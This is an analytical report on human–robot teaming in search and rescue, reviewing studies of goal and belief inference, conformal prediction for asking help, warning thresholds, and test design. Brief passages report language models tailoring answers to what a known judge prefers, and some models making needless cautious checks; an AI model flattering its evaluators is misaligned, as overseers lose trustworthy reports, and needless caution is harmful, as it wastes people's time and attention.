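*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) describes a trial with a physical robot. A person and a robot arm took turns placing nine coloured pieces on a 4×4×4 grid. Each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. Neither picture alone determined the structure, which had to match both.

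The researchers compared three robots. The first used GPT-5.4 nano, a small and fast model, to plan its moves and infer the person's picture, and GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model, to interpret the person's speech. The second was the same but did not infer the person's picture. A rule-based program checked every move these two robots proposed, for example to make sure a piece had something under it. The third robot followed a policy that learned the task by trial and error in simulation, with a second policy as its partner.

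The first robot started with four possible pictures, including one that no participant ever received, and gave each a probability of 25%. For each picture g, the model predicted what a person with that goal would do and compared this with the moves so far. The update follows Bayes' rule:

new b(g) ∝ q(e | g) × b(g)

Here b(g) is the probability of picture g, and q(e | g) is how likely the person's latest behaviour e would be if g were their goal. Suppose the person makes a move that has a 60% chance if the right picture is their goal and a 20% chance if any other picture is. The probability of the right picture then rises from 25% to 50%, and a second such move raises it to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the average probability of the right picture also rose at each of the two updates in the trial.

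| Robot | Average steps | People who finished | Average trust afterwards (68.6 before the trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Trained policy | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Five graduate students each played with all three robots in random order. Goal inference saved six steps in total across the five students, and one awkward game could account for that. Even if all five had needed fewer steps with inference, five results would agree in direction by chance one time in 16, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20 allows. Mangalindan and colleagues call the study a pilot and report no significance tests.

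Trust rose by 12.5 points with the robot that did not explicitly infer the person's goal and by 16.3 with the one that did, so most of the gain did not require that inference. People may simply have trusted the robots that they managed to finish the task with.

The trained policy did much worse, and its average of 10.2 steps understates the gap because it includes games that four people abandoned in frustration after eight to fourteen steps. This is weak evidence about inference, however, because the policy's inputs didn't include anything the person said, which may be why it did worse.

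For a rescue team, the most useful result is that the simulations predicted the trial badly. In simulation, two trained policies working together finished all ten games in an average of five steps, while two language-model planners finished only six of ten within the 15-step limit. With human teammates, the language model did better than the trained policy. A policy that has only worked with a partner trained alongside it can come to depend on that partner's behavior. The people probably also made up for some of the language model's mistakes, which a second copy of the model couldn't do.

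Better inference about what teammates know hasn't yet been shown to help a human-robot team perform. It didn't help in the burger kitchen, and the gain in the construction trial is too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that it makes people trust a robot more is no stronger.

### A hidden goal is not a missing fact

Inferring what someone wants is related to inferring what they know, but a robot can do one without the other. In the construction trial, both partners saw every piece and heard every message. Only their pictures were private, so the robot never had to consider that the person might be mistaken about the structure in front of them.

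Suppose Mara lifts the casualty and turns east. A robot that infers goals may correctly conclude that she wants to leave by the east stair, but it can't tell from that alone whether she knows the stair has collapsed. The robot may also get her goal wrong if it assumes she knows what it knows. It would then reason that she wouldn't head for a collapsed stair, so she must be taking the casualty to a room at that end of the corridor.

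To avoid this, the robot has to estimate q(e | g, β), the probability of her action given her goal g and her belief state β. Turning east is likely if she wants to leave and thinks the stair is standing. It is equally likely if she wants to reach the room and knows the stair is down. The robot can't tell these cases apart from her movement alone, so it needs other evidence, such as whether she acknowledged the warning.

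### Instructions with something missing

People also leave the robot to infer some of what they mean. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this in *Theory of Mind in Action* with a grid puzzle in which one character wants a gem behind locked doors and asks a helper for keys. In one of the 20 scenarios, the character stands beside a red door and asks for "a red key for this door". A second red door also blocks the way to the gem, so the helper should bring two red keys.

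The 52 human participants, all students, played the helper and received instructions from a simulated character. Eight of the instructions were clear, six left out something important and six had more than one meaning. Because no real person gave the instructions, the study measures how well people do the robot's job and doesn't test how well a robot works with people.

| Helper | Inferred the right goal | Put the steps of the plan in the right order |
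|---|---|---|
| People | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, two worked problems | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, seven worked examples and extra rules | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two worked problems | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven worked examples and extra rules | 80% | 70% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the models given seven examples performed about as well as people. But the participants had seen only two worked problems, and they did far better than GPT-4o did with the same two. The extra rules also told the models to infer which gem the character wanted. GPT-4o's score of 85% represents 17 correct answers out of 20, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

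People weren't a perfect standard either. In the hardest scenario, only 56% of them identified the character's goal, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both identified it with the seven examples. In the scenario with two red doors, however, DeepSeek-R1 brought one key and incorrectly described the other as blocked by walls.

The models also had to say whether each instruction was clear. GPT-4o's scores imply that it labelled all 20 instructions as unclear when given two worked examples. When given seven, it still labelled five of the eight clear instructions as unclear. A robot with that tendency might keep questioning Mara about simple requests or read hidden meanings into them.

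Saad and colleagues left out instructions based on false information, which they associate with deception or a breakdown in conversation. In a rescue, an honest teammate with outdated information can also give such instructions. Mara's request, "Meet me at the foot of the east stair", is clear, but to respond well, the robot has to recognise that she would not have made it if she had heard the warning. No scenario in the study tests whether a model can recognise this.

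### Knowing what kind of partner it is

The robot also needs to know whether its teammate is a person or a machine, because the same event justifies different assumptions about each.

| Event | What the robot can assume about the drone | What it can assume about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives | The log holds the exact words | She may have misheard, so she should repeat the important part |
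| Something comes into view | The drone registers only what its software can recognise | She may overlook it, or recognise something the software can't |
| Twenty minutes pass | The entry is unchanged but may be out of date | She may have forgotten without realising it |
| A request comes in | It probably follows a fixed format | It may leave out whatever seems obvious to her |

If a language model controls the drone, it may fail to use the right log entry even when the log is exact.

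Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, tested whether models can recognise what they are interacting with, an ability they call interlocutor awareness. A model read a single answer and chose which of five model families had written it. For families other than the tested model's own, accuracy was 33.8% if the writer had been released before the tested model's training data ended and 14.9% if it had been released later. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

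Models seemed much better at recognising their own family, but some of this may be a habit of naming themselves. On maths answers, OpenAI's models recognised their own family with an F1 score of 0.37. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses its own family's answers or credits its family with others' answers. If the nine models in the study wrote equal shares of the answers, a model that always replied "GPT" would score about 0.36.

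The study didn't test whether models could tell a person from a machine. It suggests that designers shouldn't leave a robot to guess its partner's type, since they can easily record it in advance. Choi and colleagues also found that models could use such information. When a model explaining a maths problem was told which model would solve it, weaker solvers improved by up to 10%, while the strongest barely changed.

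Knowing the partner also has a drawback. When models knew which model would judge their answers, they mostly produced answers the judge preferred. A robot that adapts to Mara in the same way might get better at seeming to understand her without knowing any more about what she has missed.

### Settings nobody has tested

All of these experiments used games or puzzles in which a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. Players in the burger game could lose at most a bonus of 15 yuan. The construction trial used a real robot, but the partners took turns, so nobody had to interpret a teammate under time pressure. None of the studies recruited rescue professionals, whose views appear in the next section.

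The experiments therefore don't show how people and robots would manage in a smoke-filled building, during a medical emergency or over a long shift in which people forget what they heard at the start. They also don't cover repairs to dangerous machinery, where one worker may wrongly think that another has cut the power. Every team had two members, so a robot never had to work out what one person believed about another, as it must with Idris and Mara. No one in the experiments held a false belief about a hazard that the robot could have corrected.

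## How reliable must the tracking be when a mistake can injure someone?

A test score gives the share of questions a model answers correctly, but a rescue team needs to know how many missions will contain a mistake. Suppose the ground robot makes n inferences about who knows what during Mara's mission. If each has a probability a of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is aⁿ. With 20 inferences, 95% accuracy gives 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two missions in three would contain an error. At 99% accuracy, about 82% of missions would be free of errors. For 95% of missions to be free of errors, the robot would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

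The models that Yin and colleagues tested as observers differ widely by this measure. On the household histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 99.4% accurate about beliefs, which would mean about 89% of missions without an error. GPT-6.1 Sol's 94.7% accuracy would mean 34%, and Claude Opus 5.5's 71.2% would mean about one in a thousand.

### When errors come together

These figures assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true in a damaged building. If a radio relay fails, the robot may misjudge what everyone on Mara's floor has heard. The table shows three ways to average 95% accuracy over 20 inferences.

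| How errors occur | Missions without an error | What the other missions look like |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36% | One or two errors in most |
| A fault in one mission in ten cuts accuracy to 59%; otherwise it is 99% | 74% | About eight errors in a mission with the fault |
| A fault in one mission in twenty makes every inference wrong | 95% | Twenty errors |

All three robots make one error per mission on average. When errors are correlated, more missions have none, but the errors are concentrated in missions where something has already gone wrong and people most need the robot to be right.

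Correlated errors also weaken backup checks. Suppose two models each miss 5% of the cases in which Mara is uninformed. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in 400 of those cases. If both read the same faulty delivery log, they may both miss as many as 1 in 20. A second check is much more useful if it uses different evidence, such as a reply from Mara.

### When to warn Mara

Most errors about what people know do no harm, so the robot should weigh each one by its consequences. Let q be the probability that Mara doesn't know the east stair is down, H the harm to expect if she doesn't know and nobody tells her, and c the cost of interrupting her. If the robot keeps quiet, the expected harm is qH. If it warns her and she understands, the cost is c. The robot should therefore warn her when

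qH > c, or equivalently q > c/H

If the team sets the harm at 1,000 and the interruption at 5, c/H is 0.005, and the robot should warn Mara unless it is more than 99.5% sure that she knows. This threshold depends only on the team's judgement that leaving her uninformed is 200 times as bad as interrupting her needlessly, so the units don't matter.

A robot that acts on the most likely answer would instead stay silent if it were 90% sure that Mara knew, accepting an expected harm of 100 to avoid a loss of 5. By the earlier calculation, if her radio sent no receipt, the chance that the warning had reached her was about 17%. In that case q is about 0.83, and the expected harm of silence is about 830.

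The threshold moves with the situation:

- If there is only one chance in ten that Mara will go near the east stair, H falls to 100 and the threshold rises to 5%.
- If only half of all radio messages get through, calling her prevents half as much harm, and the threshold for a radio call rises to 1%. The danger to her is the same, so the robot should also consider driving over.
- If driving over delays another delivery at a cost of 50, the threshold for that trip is 5%, still far below 83%.
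- If she has acknowledged the warning and the chance that she has forgotten it reaches 3% half an hour later, the expected harm is 30, and a reminder is worth its cost.

### Why the robot can't warn about everything

The rule applies to each message separately, but all the messages compete for the same radio channel and the same person's attention. Telling everyone everything may therefore not be the simplest option, even with a threshold as low as 0.5%. Every message in this invented list passes the test.

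| What the robot could tell Mara | Chance she doesn't know | Harm if she doesn't | Expected harm of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The east stair is down | 83% | 1,000 | 830 |
| Gas is leaking on the floor below | 10% | 600 | 60 |
| There is smoke at the west end of her corridor | 2% | 400 | 8 |
| A new stretcher has arrived outside | 90% | 7 | 6.3 |

The first two messages cover 98% of the expected harm. If each extra message makes Mara one percentage point less likely to take in the stair warning, it adds about 8.3 to the expected harm, more than either of the last two messages could prevent. The harm from interrupting her includes whatever the interruption makes her miss, so the robot should send the most valuable messages first and stop early.

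Attention is also scarce in real searches. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight police officers from five departments in Virginia who search towns and suburbs for missing people, often children or people with dementia. Commanders revise the plan as teams report clues, sightings and areas where they found nobody, and they have to keep scattered units up to date, usually with too few staff. One lieutenant said that "even small reductions in workload matter."

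Zhou and colleagues conclude that robots will help only if they don't create new coordination work. They recommend presenting a robot's findings as leads that officers can dismiss, and making its sensitivity adjustable, so that people don't tire of alerts. They also want a record of each change of plan, the evidence behind it and who approved it. For Mara's team, a similar record could show why the robot decided not to warn her.

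The officers had not used the robot fleets they were discussing, and their own searches cover streets and gardens, not collapsed buildings. The study doesn't measure how disruptive an interruption is, so the 5 in the example remains a judgement. A rescue team should make that judgement before a mission. Otherwise, the language model will apply a trade-off between harm and interruption that nobody has agreed to.

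### Probabilities the robot can trust

The rule works only if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that statements it assigns a 90% probability are true nine times in ten. Suppose a model assigns a 99.9% probability to Mara knowing about the stair. The robot calculates that staying silent has an expected harm of 1, so it doesn't warn her. If the model is right only 97% of the time when it assigns that probability, the expected harm is actually 30, six times the harm of a warning.

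*Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) concerns models that predict what a person is about to do from the start of a movement. It argues that accuracy alone can't show whether such a model is ready to work with people, and that researchers must check its confidence when it is given only part of the action. It recommends keeping several plausible intentions open so that a robot can wait or ask before acting on one of them.

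Declining to commit in this way is called abstention. If the robot can't tell whether Mara knows about the stair, it can ask for confirmation. A question takes about as much of her attention as a warning, so when the radio works the robot should usually warn her and ask her to repeat the message. Asking Idris whether she has acknowledged the warning takes none of her attention, and may make him realise that she hasn't. If the robot questions Mara, "Which way are you bringing him out?" is better than "Have you heard about the stair?" because she could say yes to the second while thinking of a different stair.

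The Piper Alpha disaster shows what can happen when people rely on a record without checking that others know what it says. On 6 July 1988, the day shift on the North Sea oil platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and went off duty without refitting it. A permit form recorded the unfinished job, but the night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump that evening. The resulting leak led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, criticised both the permit system and the handover between shifts. A robot would make the same mistake if it treated a logged warning as proof that Mara knows about the hazard.

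### How a robot can decide when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave language-model planners a way to decide when to ask, with a statistical guarantee. They used conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's raw confidence into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. It works as follows:

1. Researchers collect N example scenarios and label the right next step in each.
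2. The model proposes four possible steps for each scenario. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads off the model's confidence in each.
3. Each scenario gets the score κ = 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the right option.
4. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is the cut-off, q̂.
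5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q̂. If one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, q̂ is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.7. The robot then keeps every option with at least 30% confidence. If a model gave "Mara knows" 60% and "Mara doesn't know" 35%, both would stay in the set and the robot would ask.

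The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, because a poor model produces larger sets, which lead to more requests for help. In a kitchen task, the robot asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM-2L. GPT-3.5 favoured the options labelled D and E. With it, the robot still met the 85% target for choosing the right step, but asked for help 86% of the time.

For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. The guarantee then covers the whole sequence, so it accounts for errors that build up over a mission. They tested this in 50 trials with a robot arm that sorted toy food. Its plans were right in 76% of trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 41% when it couldn't ask for help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, and a medic treating a casualty would not tolerate such frequent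 requests for long.

A 99.5% guarantee would also need more examples than Ren and colleagues used. They want to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the particular set of examples they collected. At that confidence level, 400 examples can support a success rate of at most 98.9%, unless the robot always asks for help, and reaching 99.5% takes at least 919. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took them only an hour and a half, but finding 919 scenes that resemble the next collapsed building would be much harder.

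### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee rests on four assumptions, and each can fail in Mara's building.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| New scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples | A second collapse creates a situation unlike any of them |
| The text given to the model describes everything relevant | Dust hides the gap where the stair was |
| The robot can carry out the step it chooses | Rubble blocks the corridor between the robot and Mara |
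| The person it asks gives the right answer | Idris replies that Mara knows, because he believes she does |

The kitchen task shows the effect of the third assumption. The robot chose the right step 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, below the 85% target. The fourth assumption is the most troubling for a robot that tracks what its teammates know, because the person it asks may hold the false belief the robot needs to discover.

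The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios. Suppose a teammate is unaware of a hazard in 1% of them. A robot could be wrong in half of those cases and right in all the others, and still meet a 99.5% target. An engineer should therefore calibrate the robot separately on cases that involve a hazard, which are the hardest to collect.

Ren and colleagues applied the method to a robot's next step. Applying it to what a teammate knows would require examples labelled with what people actually knew, which researchers could perhaps collect by pausing rescue drills to question participants. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that could supply part of such a record. It simulates a search with one drone and one ground robot, and logs what the operator looks at, decides and does. In the paper's example, the operator finds a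 survivor, meets debris and decides to steer round it without the drone's help to save time. The log could show that an operator had a camera feed open, but not that they noticed a missing stair in it. The platform has one operator and no performance results so far. Its developers are still working on the part that would estimate the operator's intentions as probabilities.

### More assurance means more questions

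Later systems try to ask less often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to leave fewer options in its sets. (This group is separate from the two Wang-led groups behind the menu-planning tests and CoBel-World.) In a simple grid, the model plans missions such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key.

| Target | Missions planned correctly, with help if needed | Missions finished without help | Steps that needed help |
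|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 70.3% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 38.3% | 13.3% |

From the first row to the last, the share of correct missions rises by two points, but the share finished without help falls by more than half. Meeting the 99.5% that the warning rule requires would presumably mean even fewer missions finished without help.

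The model was also right in 98.1% of 80 missions on a differently shaped grid with unfamiliar objects, above the 95% target, even though its cut-off came from the old grids. This is encouraging, but the mission types were the same, and the change in surroundings was much milder than a staircase collapsing during a mission.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. A vision-language model compares descriptions of what would happen with each of several movements, with "none of the above" as a further option. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks what the person wants, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls and show it how. When the model only reasoned step by step, it often judged the situation ambiguous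 and asked for clarification nearly every time. It did better when it first listed what the person might want and then judged the movements against each possibility.

The target was 85%, and each test used 40 cases. A robot that was right in 34 of them would meet the target, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. Yuan and colleagues also recalibrate whenever they retrain the robot, because retraining changes its movements. By the same logic, a rescue robot would need recalibrating after a collapse, when nobody has time to label new examples.

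When a robot asks for help matters as well as how often it asks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a robot that asks an expert when it is unsure with one that asks equally often but at random. Asking at random lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. A separately trained predictor of uncertainty also worked better than a measure taken directly from the model's probabilities.

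### Do models weigh risk against cost?

Even a robot that estimates probabilities well must weigh them against the consequences of each choice. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether seven models do this when they work with an imperfect partner. In each of 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or pay for a backup. The rules state every probability and cost, so the researchers can calculate the best choice exactly.

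One of their examples has the same structure as the warning rule. A partner can do a job for free, but a failure costs 12. A backup costs 3.5 and always works. If the partner succeeded at an earlier job of the same kind, its chance of failing now is 26.5%. The expected loss is 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, so the model should rely on the partner. If the partner failed earlier, the expected loss is 5.88, so the model should use the backup.

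The last two columns come from scenarios in which the model could pay for a check before starting work.

| Model | Best decision | All three decisions best | Needless checks bought (of 32) | Useful checks skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
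| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect, so current models can make such choices well. The other models' mistakes came mostly from being too cautious. In 17 of the scenarios where checking was wasteful, no available check could have reduced later losses, but Claude Sonnet 5 still checked in 15 of them. In a rescue, each needless check would take up time on the channel that carries the stair warning.

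On 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models exact probabilities for the partner's current state. With these, GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new ones. Even with exact probabilities, a model can make mistakes by weighing them badly. For known hazards, the short warning program suggested earlier could compare qH with c, so the model would only need to help estimate q.

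The study has no human comparison and ran each scenario once per model. It also concerns how reliable a partner is, not what the partner knows. The scenarios give models probabilities that a real rescue team would have to estimate, so the scores measure how well models choose once the hardest part of the estimating is done.

### How many trials does a safety claim need?

Suppose a developer claims that a robot leaves a teammate unaware of a hazard in fewer than one mission in 1,000. A run of successful tests supports the claim only if a less reliable robot would probably have failed at least once. With a failure rate p, the chance of n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%:

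n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free missions needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One failure raises the requirement for the third row from about 3,000 missions to about 4,740. At two full rehearsals a day, 3,000 missions would take more than four years. A simulator could run them much faster, but the result would apply only to missions like the simulated ones.

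Existing tests are far too small to support such claims. Yin and colleagues' household results come from 43 scenarios. Even if a model made no mistakes in them, we could conclude only that its failure rate per scenario was probably below 6.7%. EnactToM's standard is three successes in a row on one task, which rules out only failure rates above 63%.

The missions also have to be independent. Three thousand missions in the same building with only the furniture moved could all trigger the same weakness in the model, or all lack the one feature that would expose it. And if the developer changes the model or its instructions after 2,000 successes, the count starts again because those successes came from a different system.

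## Which test designs reveal failures before deployment?

A long run of successful missions is weak evidence that a robot tracks what a human teammate knows if the teammate heard every warning, because a robot that never considered the teammate's knowledge would have done just as well. Before counting successes, a tester has to make sure that the robot can't pass without working out who knows what.

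### What a test has to contain

| What the test includes | What a tester might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Paired scenarios that differ only in who saw or heard one fact | The robot warned Mara because she didn't know, when it actually warns everyone |
| A full-information control | The robot can't track knowledge, when it actually can't get down the corridor |
| Scores for actions as well as answers | A robot that correctly reports Mara's ignorance will go and tell her |
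| Events that make old knowledge out of date | Someone who was right ten minutes ago is still right |
| Lost and unacknowledged messages | The robot tracks what people heard, when it only tracks what others sent |
| Irrelevant details | The model follows the evidence, when it reacts to whatever the text mentions |
| Repeated runs | A robot that succeeded once will succeed next time |
| Fresh scenarios | The model worked out an answer that it may have memorised |
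| Penalties that match the harm | The robot with the fewest mistakes is the safest |
| Ground truth taken from people | Mara knew whatever the log shows reaching her |

Some of these are easy to add. An unreadable label like the one Verma and colleagues used takes one sentence. Repeated runs take only computing time, though the tester needs to use the settings the robot will have in the field. Fresh scenarios take more work. Juneja and colleagues recommend keeping the old ones too, to check that a newer model hasn't lost an ability that an older one had.

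### Paired scenarios

Suppose the drone warns the whole team about the east stair, and someone replies, "copy, east stair is out." Mara gives the reply in one transcript, while in the other Noor, a medic on another floor, gives it and Mara says nothing. The transcripts are otherwise identical, including their last words. The robot should warn Mara only if Noor replied. A model that looks for an acknowledgement without checking who gave it will treat both transcripts the same way.

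Let w_U be the share of runs in which the robot warns Mara when she is uninformed, and w_I the share in which it warns her when she is informed. The difference

D = w_U − w_I

measures how much her knowledge affects what the robot does. A robot that warns her in 90% of the uninformed runs and 20% of the informed ones has a D of 0.7. For a robot that always warns, never warns or tosses a coin, D is about 0. Yet the robot that always warns would get a perfect score on a test in which every teammate was uninformed, as in the SimpleToM stories.

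A tester can also require the robot to get both versions right to pass a pair. Random guessing between two answers would pass a quarter of the pairs, compared with half of the single scenarios.

Passing one kind of pair shows only that the model uses one kind of evidence. A program could pass the pair with Noor by checking whose name is next to the word "copy". The test therefore needs pairs in which Mara learns about the stair in different ways, such as seeing it fall.

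### The full-information control

In Mara's rescue, a full-information control like EnactToM's would tell everyone about the stair at once. If the casualty still didn't get out, the cause would have to be something other than missing news about the stair, such as a blocked corridor. But nobody needs a warning in this run, so it can't show whether the robot can deliver one. Two more runs can separate the steps between having the log and warning Mara. The success rates below are invented.

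| What the robot receives | Runs in which it warns Mara |
|---|---|
| The radio log | 55% |
| The log and the statement "Mara doesn't know about the stair" | 80% |
| The order "Drive to Mara and tell her that the east stair is down" | 95% |

This robot fails in 5% of runs even with a direct order, so those failures come from driving or speaking. Its failure rate rises by 15 percentage points when it has to decide for itself to act on Mara's ignorance, and by another 25 when it also has to infer that she is ignorant. An engineer would start by improving the inference, perhaps by adding a record of who received what. This breakdown is approximate because stating a fact in the prompt also draws the model's attention to it.

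### What ASIST measured

The most extensive tests of this kind with human teams come from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Elliott and Sandberg (2021), in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, describe the project's AI agents as coaches that infer what people believe, predict what they will need and step in to help. Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports that researchers there collected data from 1,160 games, and calls this the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI.

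All four studies took place in Minecraft.

| Study | Players | Task | What the programs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 people playing alone | Find and treat victims in a damaged building | Inferred the player's training and predicted whom they would rescue next |
| 2 | 64 teams of three | The same, with different maps and marker keys | Inferred each player's map and key, and predicted moves and scores |
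| 3 | Teams of three, in 232 missions | Find, treat and evacuate victims | Sent the team advice by text |
| 4 | 276 people in changing teams of three, in 1,095 games | Find and disarm bombs | Sent advice, to which players could choose a reply |

The second study is the exercise with the swapped marker keys, described at the start of this report. Most of the programs in the first two studies used methods such as Bayesian networks and probabilistic programming, not language models, so their scores are poor evidence of what current language models can do. But the studies do show which measurements a tester can trust.

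### A correct prediction can come from a wrong inference

In ASIST, programs often had to predict what a player would do next. Li, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks* that a program can predict actions accurately while being wrong about what the player is thinking, because many theories of the player's thinking predict the same action. This is an identification problem, meaning that the data can't show which theory is right.

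Suppose Mara leaves by the west stair. She may have heard the warning, or she may simply want to be near the ambulance on that side. By Bayes' rule, her action changes the odds between the two theories only if one makes the action more likely than the other:

P(heard | west) / P(near | west) = [P(west | heard) / P(west | near)] × [P(heard) / P(near)]

If both theories make "west" equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same. A robot that wrongly thinks she heard the warning therefore still gets a perfect score for predicting her route. The mistake appears only when debris blocks the west stair and she heads back to the east stair because she never heard the warning.

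A tester should therefore choose moments when the theories predict different actions, and blocking the west stair creates one. Li and colleagues suggest also asking the program for the reason behind each prediction and comparing its reasons with those of human observers. This can catch a program that predicts correctly for an odd reason. But agreement shows only that the program reasons as observers do, and both may be wrong about the player.

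In ASIST's first study, a third of the players learned what a victim detector's beeps meant and how many points each type of victim was worth, another third learned only about the points, and the rest learned neither (Huang, 2023). One player who had learned neither rescued only high-risk victims in the first five minutes of each mission, so an observer concluded that the player knew they were worth more. The player may have known only that these victims would soon die.

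The best program in that study predicted the next rescue correctly 96% of the time but inferred the player's training correctly only 80% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the prediction had two possible answers and the inference had three. Still, a tester who checked only the predictions would have missed that the program got one in five inferences wrong.

### Who decides what a person knew?

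A tester needs to know what Mara actually knew to score an inference about her knowledge. The easiest source is a log of the information that reached her, but ASIST's results show that such a log can be a misleading guide to what she knew.

In the second study, programs had to infer which player had which map. The programs' accuracy didn't reliably improve during a mission. Freeman and colleagues report that players often didn't use the maps, so giving people different information doesn't guarantee that they know different things.

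Training is also an imperfect guide to what a player knows. One of Huang's players had learned both lessons but didn't use them until the second mission. An observer who inferred from the first mission that the player was untrained was wrong by the study's scoring, but may have been right about what the player had in mind at the time. A player without training could also work out what the beeps meant by watching what happened after them.

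Li and colleagues asked eight people to think aloud while searching a building with 26 areas and 20 victims, and kept 18 recordings. Statements that might contain a false belief, such as a wrong idea of which rooms the player had already searched, rose from 17.0% of the total in the first half of a mission to 34.8% in the second. One player went back into several rooms he had already cleared because he couldn't remember where he had left the last victims.

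Fifty people then watched the recordings without the spoken thoughts and predicted what each player would do.

| What the observers predicted | Number of possible answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the player would treat a victim | 2 | 56.0% |
| Whether the player would enter a room | 2 | 31.2% |
| Which room the player would go to next | Several | 58.2% |
| How the player chose whom to treat | 3 | 65.5% |
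| Whether the player knew what the beeps meant | 2 | 46.2% |
| Whether the player knew how victims were scored | 2 | 74.0% |

On questions about entering rooms, the observers were wrong much more often than they were right. Li and colleagues think one reason is that observers can't see when a player has forgotten something. A log can't record forgetting either, so a program that matched the log perfectly would also miss it.

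People who voice their thoughts leave some of them out, and Li and colleagues found the recordings too incomplete to check a program's inferences fully. Two raters sorted the statements in one recording into 27 categories and agreed on the category for only 64.4% of them.

Pausing the task to ask questions gives more complete answers, but a question can change the beliefs it is meant to measure. Asking Mara whether the east stair is standing may make her suspect that it isn't. A tester can instead ask which way she plans to leave and mix this with questions about other things. The tester can then end the scenario so that the questions don't affect later scores.

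### Did the machine advisers help?

In the third study, six advisers watched teams search and sent them written messages. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions. The advisers did not know in advance where the victims were, but they could follow every player's actions and field of view, far more than a robot in Mara's building could do.

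In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages by content and compared the mix with each team's score in its second mission.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information, such as where a victim is | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status, such as the time left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

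In one mission, an adviser sent the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times. This plausibly did no good, but correlations can't establish Williams and colleagues' conclusion that information had a positive effect and encouragement a negative one. Advisers may have sent more encouragement to teams that were struggling. The figures are also shares of each adviser's messages, so a higher share of encouragement means a lower share of everything else. Every team in the analysis had an adviser, so the results can't show whether having one was better than having none.

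A better test would randomly assign teams to an ordinary adviser, no adviser, or an adviser that sends the same number of messages but at times unrelated to what the team needs. If teams did no better with the ordinary adviser than with the badly timed one, any benefit from the adviser would not come from its inferences about the team.

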